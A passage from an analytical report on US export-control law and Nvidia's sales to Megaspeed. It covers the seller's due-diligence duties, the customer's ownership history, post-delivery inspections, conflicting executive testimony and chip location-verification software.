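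Export lawyers described the guidance to their clients in different terms. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* advised that companies dealing in these chips "must conduct heightened due diligence", which is almost Geraghty's position. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* said the guidance "urges" exporters to act, and Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* called the checks "recommended". The softer wording is closer to the guidance's text. A law firm still has good reason to write "must", because a client that skips a recommended check may later have to explain why.

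Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025) gives the best account of how the guidance could still hurt a seller. BIS issued two other documents the same day as the guidance. One warned that using certain advanced chips made in China risked breaking General Prohibition Ten, because there was a "high probability" that somebody had needed a licence to design or make them. The other warned that a supplier could need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The firm believes that all three documents depend on the full definition of knowledge, and that BIS was preparing to bring cases based on awareness of a high probability.

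BIS tells the whole industry what it regards as suspicious so that no company can easily claim it didn't know. A seller that read the May 2025 list and then shipped to a buyer with an undisclosed parent company would struggle to argue that it saw nothing suspicious. But for sales in 2023 or 2024, BIS would have to rely on the older red flags and on what was obvious at the time.

### When the whole market looks suspicious

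The best argument for reading the seller's duties broadly is that, even if only red flags trigger the duty to inquire, as BIS says, they were everywhere in the Asian market for AI chips. If so, Nvidia almost always had a duty to inquire and could rarely rely on the passage about taking a customer's word.

Smuggled chips and chips used by remote access together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia, which designed the chips, would have found it hard to overlook trade on that scale. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that some chips even reached Chinese universities that the US government had blacklisted.

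A seller of AI servers tends to know more about its customers than a seller of ordinary electronics does. BIS made this point in December 2024, when it added a red flag for orders whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain. It wrote that the uncertainty is especially suspicious for goods where a seller would typically have that information, such as advanced computing items. A much older red flag, for customers with little business background, closely fits a newly formed company that buys thousands of AI servers.

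This argument doesn't distinguish between knowing that some customers in a market will divert products and knowing that a particular customer will. Suppose a seller knows that each of its 100 customers in a region has an independent 10% chance of sending servers to China. The chance that none will do so is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000, so the seller can be practically certain that at least one will. Yet the risk for any single customer is only 10%, which is not a high probability. General Prohibition Ten requires knowledge of a violation in connection with "the item", so on its most natural reading a general awareness of smuggling is not enough.

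Red flags help a seller move from suspecting a market to suspecting a specific customer. Suppose a buyer has a 10% risk of being a smuggler, and a warning sign is five times as common among smugglers as among honest buyers. Seeing that sign raises the risk to about 36%, and a second, unrelated sign of the same strength raises it to about 74%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why BIS wants sellers to consider all the circumstances together. The same reasoning shows why the two broadest flags in the May 2025 list are weak, since a sign equally common among smugglers and honest buyers leaves the risk at 10%.

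The case for reading the seller's duty narrowly starts with the text of the EAR. The regulations permit whatever they do not restrict, and BIS's guidance on customers does not claim to change them. BIS proposed adding a reasonable-person test to the definition of knowledge in 2004, but the definition still does not include one. When BIS wanted sellers to carry out particular checks, it specified them, as it did for listed owners in 2025 and for chip exporters in 2026. Its October 2023 rule also added due diligence requirements, but these were to help chip factories identify restricted designs, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. BIS could have used that rule to put general duties on chip designers but did not.

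Much of what looked suspicious was also legal. BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. Before November 2026, US export controls therefore did not bar data centres from renting chips to users in countries where shipping the chips would have needed a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Grunewald's figure of almost half combines this trade with smuggling. A seller that found Chinese tenants on a Singapore customer's servers had not necessarily found a violation, but it should have asked who owned the customer and whether the tenants had military ties.

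The broad reading is stronger on the duty to ask, because little is needed to raise a red flag. A large order from an unfamiliar company in a market known for smuggling should have been enough. The narrow reading is stronger on guilt, because showing knowledge requires much more evidence, including what the seller had seen about that customer and what it did next.

### Three claims about Nvidia

In public debate, people have switched between three claims that the law treats very differently: that Nvidia had to know who its buyer was, that it had to find out where the chips went afterwards, and that it knew they were going to China.

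The claim about the buyer's identity has the most support, because ownership alone could decide whether a Singapore sale needed a licence. Greenberg Traurig calls robust checks on ownership and control "essential". But before November 2026 no general rule required a chip seller to investigate the ownership of a customer that raised no suspicion. The seller could accept an answer that looked honest, though from January 2025 the sale could be a violation if that answer was false. "Had to know" is a fair warning about that risk, but it overstates what the EAR required of Nvidia. Where a server maker made the sale, the server maker, not Nvidia, would ordinarily have decided whether it needed a licence.

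There is much less support for a duty to find out where the chips went. Before a sale, a seller that sees red flags should ask about the final destination, and it must not go ahead if it knows that the buyer plans an unlawful reexport. After delivery, no general rule required it to trace the chips. In May 2025 BIS recommended site visits to confirm a data centre's assurances, but its seven checks did not include returning months later to count the servers. New information could still reach the seller, for example through a repair request from China, and General Prohibition Ten would then limit what it could do. After delivery, a seller therefore may not ignore signs of diversion that reach it, but it does not have to look for them, provided that it does not deliberately avoid learning of them.

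Under the rules that depend on knowledge, a company that could have discovered the diversion would not have had knowledge of it if it had no warning and did not avoid learning the facts. Huang's defenders therefore claim more than they need to when they insist there was "no way" for Nvidia to know. Their claim invites critics to point to every check Nvidia could have made, including many that the law did not require.

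Whether Nvidia actually knew that its chips were going to China is a question of evidence. A customer's message about Shenzhen would be strong evidence, as would an employee's report that a compliance officer chose not to read. Huang has denied that Nvidia knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who was diverting them. His account of the inspections at Megaspeed shows that Nvidia's staff became suspicious and that the company then stopped selling, as BIS recommends when a seller's doubts remain. If the suspicions began before the last shipments, investigators would need to know how strong they were and what Nvidia did about them before it shipped. Suspicions that arose only after the last delivery could not make the earlier sales knowing violations.

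## Checking a new customer: Megaspeed in 2023

Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a customer in 2023. In December 2026 Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told House members under oath that the company's vetting at the time had found no red flags. Neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its ownership structure worried senior staff, according to B.T.'s *Nvidia så ingen faresignaler ved omstridt chipkunde* (2026), a Danish version of a Reuters report on the transcript. BIS's guidance let Nvidia take Megaspeed's word about who owned it unless there were red flags, in which case Nvidia should have asked more questions before going ahead. Company filings and later reporting show fairly well what a reviewer could have found.

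### From 7Road to Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company. 7Road's owners include China's central government and several local governments, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). Megaspeed was founded in 2015 as 7Road International. It became Megaspeed International in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters profile that draws on business filings.

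7Road then sold Megaspeed to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le. In November 2023 Huang Le Ltd. sold it to a Singapore shell company with no visible business of its own. Four days later Megaspeed became an Nvidia Cloud Partner, a status Nvidia gives to approved companies that rent out its chips. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) gives this sequence in a summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

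The shell company, Swiftdata, was formed in October 2023. Its owner was Tan Yong Peng, a Singapore citizen also known as James Tan, who became a director of Swiftdata on October 31 and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later. At about the same time, Alice Huang gave up the title of managing director, which she had held for eight months.

BIS's rule on Chinese-owned buyers took effect that November, on the 17th. Nobody has shown that the rule prompted the sale to Tan, and Megaspeed had already left 7Road by then. But Nvidia's compliance staff needed to know about the rule, and the timing was a good reason to ask why Alice Huang was selling.

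Megaspeed's big purchases came later, after it set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in early 2024. The *Times* found in trade records that Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion, between June 2024 and June 2025. Most came from Aivres, a California server maker whose Chinese parent, Inspur, is on the Entity List.

Other counts are higher because they cover more time or more importers. Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to count $4.6 billion of imports, or about 136,000 chips, by November 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026) cites a later *Times* figure of at least $4.8 billion for one Megaspeed affiliate. According to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026), $787 million worth of chips arrived after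 Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off.

The servers went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Several of these centres were in Johor, the Malaysian state across the border from Singapore. Megaspeed's largest site by far was at Bridge Data Centres, a Bain Capital company that later cut ties with Megaspeed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026).

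### Who owned it

A reviewer in November 2023 could easily have found the link to 7Road, because Megaspeed's former name was in its business filings. Tracing 7Road's state investors took more work, but the *Times* did it with WireScreen and Sayari, commercial databases of the kind compliance departments use. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) also found a network of companies connecting Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment.

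Businesses often sell subsidiaries, and a former Chinese parent does not make a company Chinese. The reviewer needed to know whether 7Road had kept any influence over Megaspeed, for example through a loan to the company, an option to buy it back, or a right to choose its directors. The sale contract, proof that the buyer had paid a realistic price, and a signed statement from both sides that 7Road kept no rights would have largely settled the question.

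These questions were more pressing because Alice Huang, the first person to buy Megaspeed from 7Road, had ties to the seller. Before joining Megaspeed, she had been executive director of a Shanghai fund that had invested in 7Road.

Swiftdata was a separate concern. It was about a month old when it bought Megaspeed, and it gave its main activity as hosting services. A *Times* reporter who went to its address in 2025 found an accounting firm whose employees did not know how to reach Tan. This is less suspicious than it sounds, because holding companies often have no staff and use an accountant's address. It was harder to explain how Tan had come to own a company that would soon be buying billions of dollars' worth of servers.

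Nvidia could have asked Tan what he had paid for Megaspeed, where the money came from, and whether he held the shares for anyone else. Bank records showing that he had used his own money, with a signed declaration that he was the true owner, would have been a good answer. If he had refused to provide them, Nvidia should have held off on selling to Megaspeed. The filings alone could not show whether Tan was the true owner, because a nominee (someone who holds shares on another person's behalf) also appears in them as the owner.

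### Where it was run from

The new test covered both a company's ownership and the location of its headquarters, and the later evidence on headquarters is more awkward for Nvidia. The *Times* reported that business records and Tan's own social media account placed him in Shanghai. A human resources manager at Megaspeed's Singapore office said that most of the directors were in China and seldom visited, and that Tan was never there. Only two employees were in the office that day. Senator Cotton's office wrote to the Commerce Department about the executives' whereabouts the same month, but the letter relied on press reporting and added no independent evidence.

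All of this describes Megaspeed in 2025, but it may have been run differently two years earlier, and nobody has published evidence of where its directors worked in November 2023. A reviewer could have asked then where Tan lived, who made day-to-day decisions, and from which office. Employment contracts, an office lease and minutes of board meetings in Singapore would have supported Megaspeed's account. If Tan had said he ran the company from Shanghai, Nvidia would have had to consider whether Megaspeed's headquarters was in China, whatever the share register showed.

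The reviewer also needed to know where the servers would go. Speedmatrix did not yet exist, so Megaspeed might have had only plans to show. A contract with a named data centre for enough space and power would have been the best evidence that the plans were real.

### No revenue and little cash

Megaspeed's accounts for 2023 report no revenue and a loss of $21,283. Nvidia could not have read them in November, because the year was not over, but it could have asked for interim figures and the previous year's accounts. The lack of revenue fitted one of the oldest items on BIS's list, a customer with little or no business background, but it was a weak warning by itself. A new cloud provider has nothing to rent out until it has chips, and in 2023 investors were funding many such companies.

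Megaspeed's orders made it a much more worrying customer because they were so large relative to its cash. It had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, enough for about 170 chips at the average price of about $34,000 implied by Bloomberg's totals. One shipment on June 27, 2024 was worth $25.4 million, more than four times that cash balance.

How soon Nvidia could have noticed this mismatch depends on what Megaspeed told Nvidia about its plans. If Megaspeed applied in 2023 to buy a few hundred chips, its funding needed little explanation. If it described a business worth billions, Nvidia should have asked at once who was paying. In either case, Nvidia had another chance to ask in mid-2024, before the large shipments began.

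A loan agreement with a known bank would have been reassuring. So would contracts with tenants who had agreed to pay in advance, even Chinese tenants, since renting to them was generally legal. But if a single Chinese tenant was financing the whole business, Nvidia would have needed to find out whether that tenant also controlled it.

The *Times* could not establish where the money came from, and the later accounts do not show it. Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, AsiaOne reports, but the company's cash-flow statement lists only $844,555 under investing activities for 2024. Suppliers' credit or leases might account for the difference. Nvidia was in a better position than the *Times* to ask for the paperwork.

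### What Nvidia's reviewers knew

In Teter's interview, lawmakers pointed out that Megaspeed had no revenue and that its owner looked like a shell company. Teter was not sure whether the reviewers had those records. If they did, their lack of concern is hard to defend, because a company with no track record and a month-old owner gave them strong reason to ask further questions. If they didn't, Teter's statement that they found no red flags is weak evidence that there were none.

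The second version may be legally safer for Nvidia, because carelessness alone does not count as knowledge under the EAR. Deliberately avoiding the documents could count, but no published evidence suggests that Nvidia did so.

Nvidia maintained that Megaspeed was not a Chinese company. In October 2025 its spokesman, John Rizzo, told the *Times* that the compliance team had looked into Megaspeed and found that the company that owned and ran it had its headquarters outside China and had "no China shareholders". The filings support the claim about ownership, since Swiftdata is a Singapore company and Tan is a Singapore citizen. They give much less support to the claim that Swiftdata operated Megaspeed, because Swiftdata had no visible staff.

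Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, took the opposite view. He told the *Times* that Megaspeed raised "many red flags", including its claims about its ownership and its possible ties to sanctioned organisations. He said these should have made Nvidia's executives question whether to let it have the chips, and that it was "hard to see a justification for taking that risk".

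Bartnick makes the stronger case on whether Nvidia needed to ask questions, but he was speaking with two years' hindsight. The best-documented link to a sanctioned organisation, the purchases from Inspur's subsidiary, dates from 2024, so a 2023 review could not have found it. He was also judging whether the risk was sensible, while the legal test was whether Nvidia was aware of a high probability that Megaspeed had a Chinese parent or headquarters. The ownership history, the shell company and the lack of a track record were together enough to require further inquiry, but they fall well short of proving that Megaspeed had a Chinese parent or headquarters.

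In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026), which made Teter's testimony public, the chairmen said there were "real questions on whether NVIDIA maintained basic export control compliance systems". The review file would answer many of them, because it should show what Nvidia asked Megaspeed, what Megaspeed replied, and who decided the replies were good enough.

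### What emerged after 2023

Several of the most striking facts about Megaspeed could not have affected its first approval because they came later. Speedmatrix's registered address, a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign on it, dates from 2024 at the earliest. In April 2026, Swiftdata moved its registered address to a unit occupied by an interior design firm (Liang 2026, *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*).

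But Nvidia was still responsible for checking its customer after the approval. In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia, and US officials then told Nvidia about their concerns, according to the *Times*. Late that year US authorities asked for records related to Megaspeed, and in May 2025 BIS asked Nvidia for a broad set of sales records, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026).

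These approaches should have prompted Nvidia to review Megaspeed again and repeat its questions about Tan, the money and the headquarters. According to the *Times*, Megaspeed bought about $1 billion of Nvidia technology in the three months after the shipments began, and roughly another $1 billion in the next nine. So about half of the purchases came after the BIS visit, when Nvidia had, or would soon have, much better reasons for suspicion than in 2023.

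### The chief executive's personal tie

A romance between a seller's executive and a customer's executive can distort the seller's judgement of whether chips are going to China, though it is not itself evidence that they are. Staff may hesitate to challenge a customer who is close to their boss. The boss may also hear things in private, such as who is financing the customer, that never reach the people doing the checks. BIS could still argue that the company knew these things.

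The usual remedy is for the executive to disclose the relationship and take no further part in decisions about that customer. This is harder for a chief executive, because almost everyone at the company, including the general counsel, ultimately answers to him. He should tell the board, which can have independent directors or outside lawyers oversee the account. They should then order a new check of the customer, since the earlier one may have depended on his goodwill. They should also ask him for anything he has learned about the customer's business.

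Jensen Huang says the affair began in late 2024, about a year after Nvidia approved Megaspeed. If so, it cannot explain the approval. It is unclear when the two first met, but they were together at a bar in Taipei in June 2024, weeks before the large shipments began. Another guest told the *Times* that Alice Huang had bet she could get Jensen Huang to join the group, and that he appeared at once. Nvidia said its sales teams often ask him to meet groups of customers. An evening like that is ordinary salesmanship and would not normally require him to recuse himself.

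By then the filings no longer listed Alice Huang as managing director, although she had also described herself as Megaspeed's chief executive. *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's statement that she has had no role there since that month. An Nvidia lawyer told a White House official that she was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she made out, but Singapore says she played down her role. Whichever account is right, a sound conflict-of-interest policy would cover anyone who speaks for a customer, because people can keep their influence after giving up a title.

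Once the Megaspeed affair had begun, Nvidia should have kept Jensen Huang away from the account, but it did not. In 2025 he met Alice Huang, a Megaspeed lawyer and two senior Nvidia executives, and they discussed a Singapore government investigation, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter learned of the meeting by email and understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to the lawyer and to Alice Huang, then raised the matter with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. When Teter asked BIS's enforcement officials about their Megaspeed investigation, they replied that it would be "highly unusual" to discuss it.

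Teter did all this without knowing about the affair. He testified that he learned of it from a *Financial Times* story, according to Bardella's (2026) commentary in *THE AGENDA*, which cites the transcript by page. Asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said one "must consider the possibility". The committee's Republican majority chose that quotation for its summary, and it falls short of an accusation. But Nvidia's chief lawyer had used his access to BIS on a customer's behalf without knowing a fact he needed to decide whether he should.

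The relationship evidently did not protect Megaspeed in the end. Nvidia's sales to it stopped in June 2025, and Teter says he ordered the formal block that October. By Jensen Huang's account, the affair was still going on at both points. Nvidia might have acted sooner without the affair, perhaps when US authorities first asked for records in late 2024.

As late as October 30, 2026, EconoTimes was still reporting that Jensen Huang described the Megaspeed ties as routine. After Huang resigned, Nvidia's chairman told investors that Huang had disclosed behaviour "inconsistent with the company's code of conduct" (Kahl, 2026, *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal*). According to Teter, the board hired the law firm Wachtell to examine the relationship and whether Alice Huang had worked with any Chinese government agency. For export compliance, Wachtell would also need to establish whether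 anyone at Nvidia treated Megaspeed more leniently because of her.

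## Checking where the chips are after delivery

Approving a customer only determines whether a sale can go ahead. In 2025 Nvidia also sent staff to Megaspeed's data centres to check whether the servers were still where they were supposed to be. No general rule required these visits, but what the staff learned could limit what Nvidia was legally allowed to do next.

### What a seller owes once the goods have gone

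Suppose a seller lawfully delivers 1,000 servers to a data centre in Malaysia, then learns from a repair request that 200 of them are in Shenzhen without the required licence. General Prohibition Ten bars the seller from repairing those 200 or sending parts for them, but it can keep servicing the other 800, which were not involved in any violation.

A new order from the same customer is riskier, because a seller that knows about the 200 servers would struggle to deny that it was aware of a high probability of more diversion. Unless the customer has a convincing explanation, the seller has to stop supplying it.

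The EAR do not generally require the seller to recover the 200 diverted servers, report the customer or count the remaining 800. The seller can voluntarily tell BIS what it knows, and it can ask BIS for permission to do work on the diverted servers that the prohibition would otherwise forbid. It would have to keep checking where the servers are if BIS had made that a condition of a licence, but a sale that needs no licence has no such conditions.

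These rules give companies a reason not to inspect their customers, since an inspection may reveal something that forces them to stop selling. The EAR limit this incentive by treating deliberate avoidance of facts as evidence of knowledge. A seller that has never inspected any customer is probably not avoiding facts, but one that cancels a planned visit because an employee has warned that the servers are gone probably is. By late 2024 US officials had told Nvidia of their concerns about Megaspeed, so a decision not to check would have been hard to defend, but Nvidia still deserves some credit for checking.

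Megaspeed has faced a stricter limit under the Entity List since November 23, 2026. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the company now needs licences for American goods, software and technology. A supplier may therefore need a licence to send Megaspeed a replacement part, even for a server that has never left Malaysia. But the listing does not require Nvidia to account for chips it delivered earlier.

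### The visits to Megaspeed's sites

Teter told House members that Nvidia had been "in the middle of our own post-delivery verification" and could not get the access it wanted. He recalled that a visit to Malaysia led him to say, "Let's block them now," according to Raw Story's *5 explosive admissions from Nvidia lawyer in closed-door hearing transcript* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the verification was meant to check whether the hardware had reached the place and the customer named in the sales paperwork.

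Huang told the Senate that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia's people to look at "some of the boxes", which fits Teter's account. People in the computer trade also call a server a box, so Huang may have meant either packing crates that nobody would open or servers already in racks.

Refusing to open a sealed crate is more suspicious than refusing to let visitors near running machines. A cloud provider might have a good reason to keep visitors away from running machines, because its tenants expect it to protect their data, but a sealed crate contains no tenant's data. The crate might be waiting for floor space or electricity, yet its owner has paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for a server that is earning nothing, and an honest owner loses little by opening it.

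For a full count, Nvidia's staff would have had to match the serial number of every server shipped to Megaspeed with a machine they had seen. They could not do this while some boxes were off limits. The visit did not prove that any chips had gone to China, since the unopened boxes may have contained what their labels said, but Nvidia could not confirm that all the chips were there.

On December 1, Huang assured the House in writing that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had diverted no chips to China. In the version for the Senate two days later, he wrote only, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, noted that a finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict the second statement. The inspections could support only the Senate version, since Nvidia had not been able to establish what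 Megaspeed did with all of its servers.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials had also made an on-site check at Megaspeed in June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang. The presence of Singaporean officials suggests that the check took place in Singapore, but Megaspeed's servers were in Malaysia and Indonesia. The departments did not say what the agents found.

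Malaysian officials had also visited data centres that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, rented for its servers. The trade ministry called the visits routine monitoring and denied that it had cleared the company (Tan, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, 2026). On November 13, 2026, the ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had sent any chips abroad (Reuters, *Malaysia says it is investigating if any chips linked to SpeedMatrix*, 2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there was no indication that chips had left the country (The Star, *No indication AI chips were exported from Malaysia in NVIDIA-Megaspeed case*, 2026). His remark is weak evidence because officials were still investigating, and customs records would not show a shipment that a smuggler had hidden or mislabelled.

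### June or October

The two departments say that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the month after BIS asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales. Huang accepted that date before the Senate and said the decision followed the inspections. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee says Teter testified that he directed Nvidia to block sales to Megaspeed in October 2025.

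Both dates could be right if Nvidia stopped selling in June and made the ban formal in October, or if it extended the ban in October to Speedmatrix, which the committee says Nvidia also blocked. The extension would have mattered because Speedmatrix was importing the servers, and a search of orders for the name "Megaspeed" would have missed its orders. Teter may instead have been wrong about the month.

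The reasons the two men gave are harder to reconcile. Huang said inspections led to the decision in June, while Teter connected his order to the Malaysia visit. If only one visit mattered and it led to an order in October, it cannot also explain why sales stopped in June. BIS's request for records is then the more likely reason, which would mean Nvidia acted because investigators were asking questions, not because its own checks had worked. If there were several visits, the two accounts may be consistent. Nvidia could settle the matter by publishing the dates of the visits and of each block-list entry.

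The October date would also put the block in the same month as the *New York Times* investigation, when Nvidia's spokesman told the newspaper that the company's compliance team had found no Chinese shareholders behind Megaspeed. That could have been true, but if Teter had already ordered the block, Nvidia was publicly defending Megaspeed's ownership while refusing to supply Megaspeed because of what had happened at its data centres.

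In giving a figure of $787 million for shipments that arrived after June, Stanciuc assumes that a ban was already in place. If Nvidia had no formal ban until October, some of those chips arrived while its own rules still allowed the sale. Others may have come from stock that server makers already held, and it is unclear whether Nvidia had told them of the block.

Huang and Teter may also disagree about when Huang learned of the block. Huang told the House that he learned of it only after the fact and did not know the reason. *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP, highlights a passage in which Teter described telling Huang about it. Raw Story writes that Teter told Huang to block the sales, but Teter does not name the person he was speaking to in the words it quotes.

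If Teter gave the order and then informed Huang, both accounts of the timing are true. Huang's claim not to know the reason is less plausible. A general counsel who tells his chief executive that the company has cut off a customer worth billions of dollars would normally explain why, and Huang had a personal reason to remember the answer. Hanson reports that Brian Mast, who questioned both men, said he "certainly" believed Teter more, although Mast had been one of Huang's harshest critics throughout.

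The disagreement matters more for Huang's credibility than for Nvidia's liability. Teter was responsible for export compliance, so BIS could easily attribute his knowledge to the company.

### Fifty chips and the limits of a partial check

Teter also indicated that in 2025 he might not have seen a customer's failure to confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee listed the remark under "questionable compliance standards" but did not say whose chips they were or what explanation the customer had given.

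Fifty chips would fill about six servers and make up about 0.04 percent of the roughly 136,000 chips that Bloomberg counted in Megaspeed's imports. An operator of that size always has some machines out for repair, in storage or in transit between buildings, so it may still have a chip that an inspector could not find on one afternoon. To that extent, Teter's view is reasonable.

No exception in the licence rules covers small quantities of these chips, so sending even one to China without a licence can be a violation. The customer's explanation matters more than the number of missing chips. Fifty missing chips need not be a concern if the customer produces a repair order listing their serial numbers and the repair shop confirms it. If the customer refuses to say where the hardware is, even one missing server justifies more questions.

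An inspector rarely has time to see every machine, and simple arithmetic shows how much a sample can reveal. As an illustration, suppose that 1 percent of the servers at a very large site are missing. The inspector picks serial numbers at random from the sales records and asks to see those machines. Each pick has a 99 percent chance of being a server that is present, so the chance of finding nothing wrong is:

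chance of missing the problem = 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of servers checked

If 1 percent of the servers at a large site are missing, 100 random checks have about a 37 percent chance of failing to detect that any are gone, and 300 checks have about a 5 percent chance. The same number of checks does slightly better at a smaller site because it covers more of the total. If 10 of 1,000 servers are missing, the chances are about 35 and 3 percent.

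The inspector has to use the sales records to choose which servers to check. Someone who only reads the labels on the servers in the aisles can check thousands without discovering that any are missing.

Now suppose the site should have 10,000 servers, of which 9,500 are in racks and 500 are said to be in crates that nobody may open. The 100 missing servers all belong to the crated group. An inspector who checked every rack would find all 9,500 servers in place, but could conclude only that at most 500 servers, or 5 percent, are missing.

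A random sample of 300 serial numbers from this site would include about 15 servers that are supposed to be in crates. If the inspector replaces those 15 with servers that are easier to reach, the report will be clean but will provide no information about the crates. Insisting on seeing them will either reveal the gap or lead to a refusal, which the inspector should report. Nvidia's staff seem to have taken this approach, since Teter called their lack of access a "good reason" for the block.

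Inspectors can be fooled even when they open the crates. US prosecutors allege that Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and others used heat guns to move serial-number labels and showed auditors dummy servers. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026). A careful inspector would switch on the machines in the sample and read the identity stored in each chip, which is much harder to fake than a label.

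### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is meant to do something similar without a visit. Nvidia originally presented it as an "opt-in" tool for managing data centres, but by December 2025 the trade press was describing it as a way to catch smugglers, as in Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* (GPUs are the chips at issue here). According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), the service became generally available in May 2026, free of charge, and also monitors the health of the chips and the integrity of the systems.

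The operator installs a program on its servers that reports to a service Nvidia runs. In late 2025 Nvidia said it could estimate a chip's location from how long messages took to travel between the chip and Nvidia's computers. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds of a query must have come from no more than 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Johor and neighbouring Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen could not reply to a computer in Singapore in less than about 26 milliseconds, however good its connection.

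A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little, because a busy network in Johor can cause the same delay as a long cable to China. The timing is also useless if another machine in Johor can reply in the chip's place. Nvidia's recent chips can sign their messages with built-in secret cryptographic keys, and requiring that signature makes the check much harder to cheat.

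The software cannot locate a chip that is switched off, offline or still in a crate, or one whose owner never installed the program. Nvidia receives no signal in any of these cases, so it cannot tell from the software alone whether a chip has been smuggled. A missing signal is useful only if somebody compares the chips that report with a full list of the chips delivered, and then asks about the rest. For a site like the one in Malaysia, that comparison could at least give Nvidia a list of the boxes it needed to open.

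The software also cannot detect whether a tenant is using the chips lawfully. If a Chinese company rents a server in Johor, the server is still where it should be, so a location check would not flag it.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software lets operators verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia also plans to use it to apply the new remote access rules, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The requirement is Nvidia's own policy, although some bills in Congress would make location checks compulsory. As announced, it does not cover American cloud providers or foreign companies that buy servers for their own use, so a smuggler could avoid it by posing as such a buyer.

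Fleet Intelligence was not in place when Nvidia was selling to Megaspeed, so Nvidia had no data from it to ignore. In future, the software will make it harder for Nvidia to claim it did not know about a problem. If 200 servers in Johor stop reporting in the same week and their owner will not explain why, Nvidia will have that information, and shipping the owner more servers would look like conscious disregard.

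### Whether smuggled systems work without Nvidia

In June 2026, Huang told shareholders that building AI data centres from diverted products would be a dead end because Nvidia would not support or repair them, The Next Web reported. He said advanced data centres are "massive integrated systems" that need trusted hardware, software and "continuing support".

He has a point about the largest installations. A system that trains a leading AI model may link tens of thousands of chips, and faults in a few of them can interrupt the whole job. An operator without Nvidia's support will lose time finding those faults and run short of official spare parts. General Prohibition Ten requires Nvidia to refuse support once it knows that a system has been diverted.

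Smugglers do not have to build on that scale, though. Engineers can run a single eight-chip server, or a few dozen, without a support contract, and can repair one broken machine with parts from another. The Next Web put the grey-market price in China of a server with Nvidia's B300 chips at about $1 million, nearly twice the American list price. Part of that premium pays for scarcity and the smuggler's risk, but few buyers would pay it for equipment they expected to fail. Grunewald's estimate of how much of China's computing power comes from smuggling and remote access also suggests that many smuggled machines are running.

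By December Huang had told the Senate that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He may still believe that those computers work badly. If they need Nvidia's help as much as he told shareholders, some of their owners will ask for it, perhaps through a customer in another country. Each request gives Nvidia a chance to find out where a server is. To use that chance, its support staff would have to check serial numbers against sales records and report any mismatch to compliance staff.

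## Sales that pass through server makers and resellers

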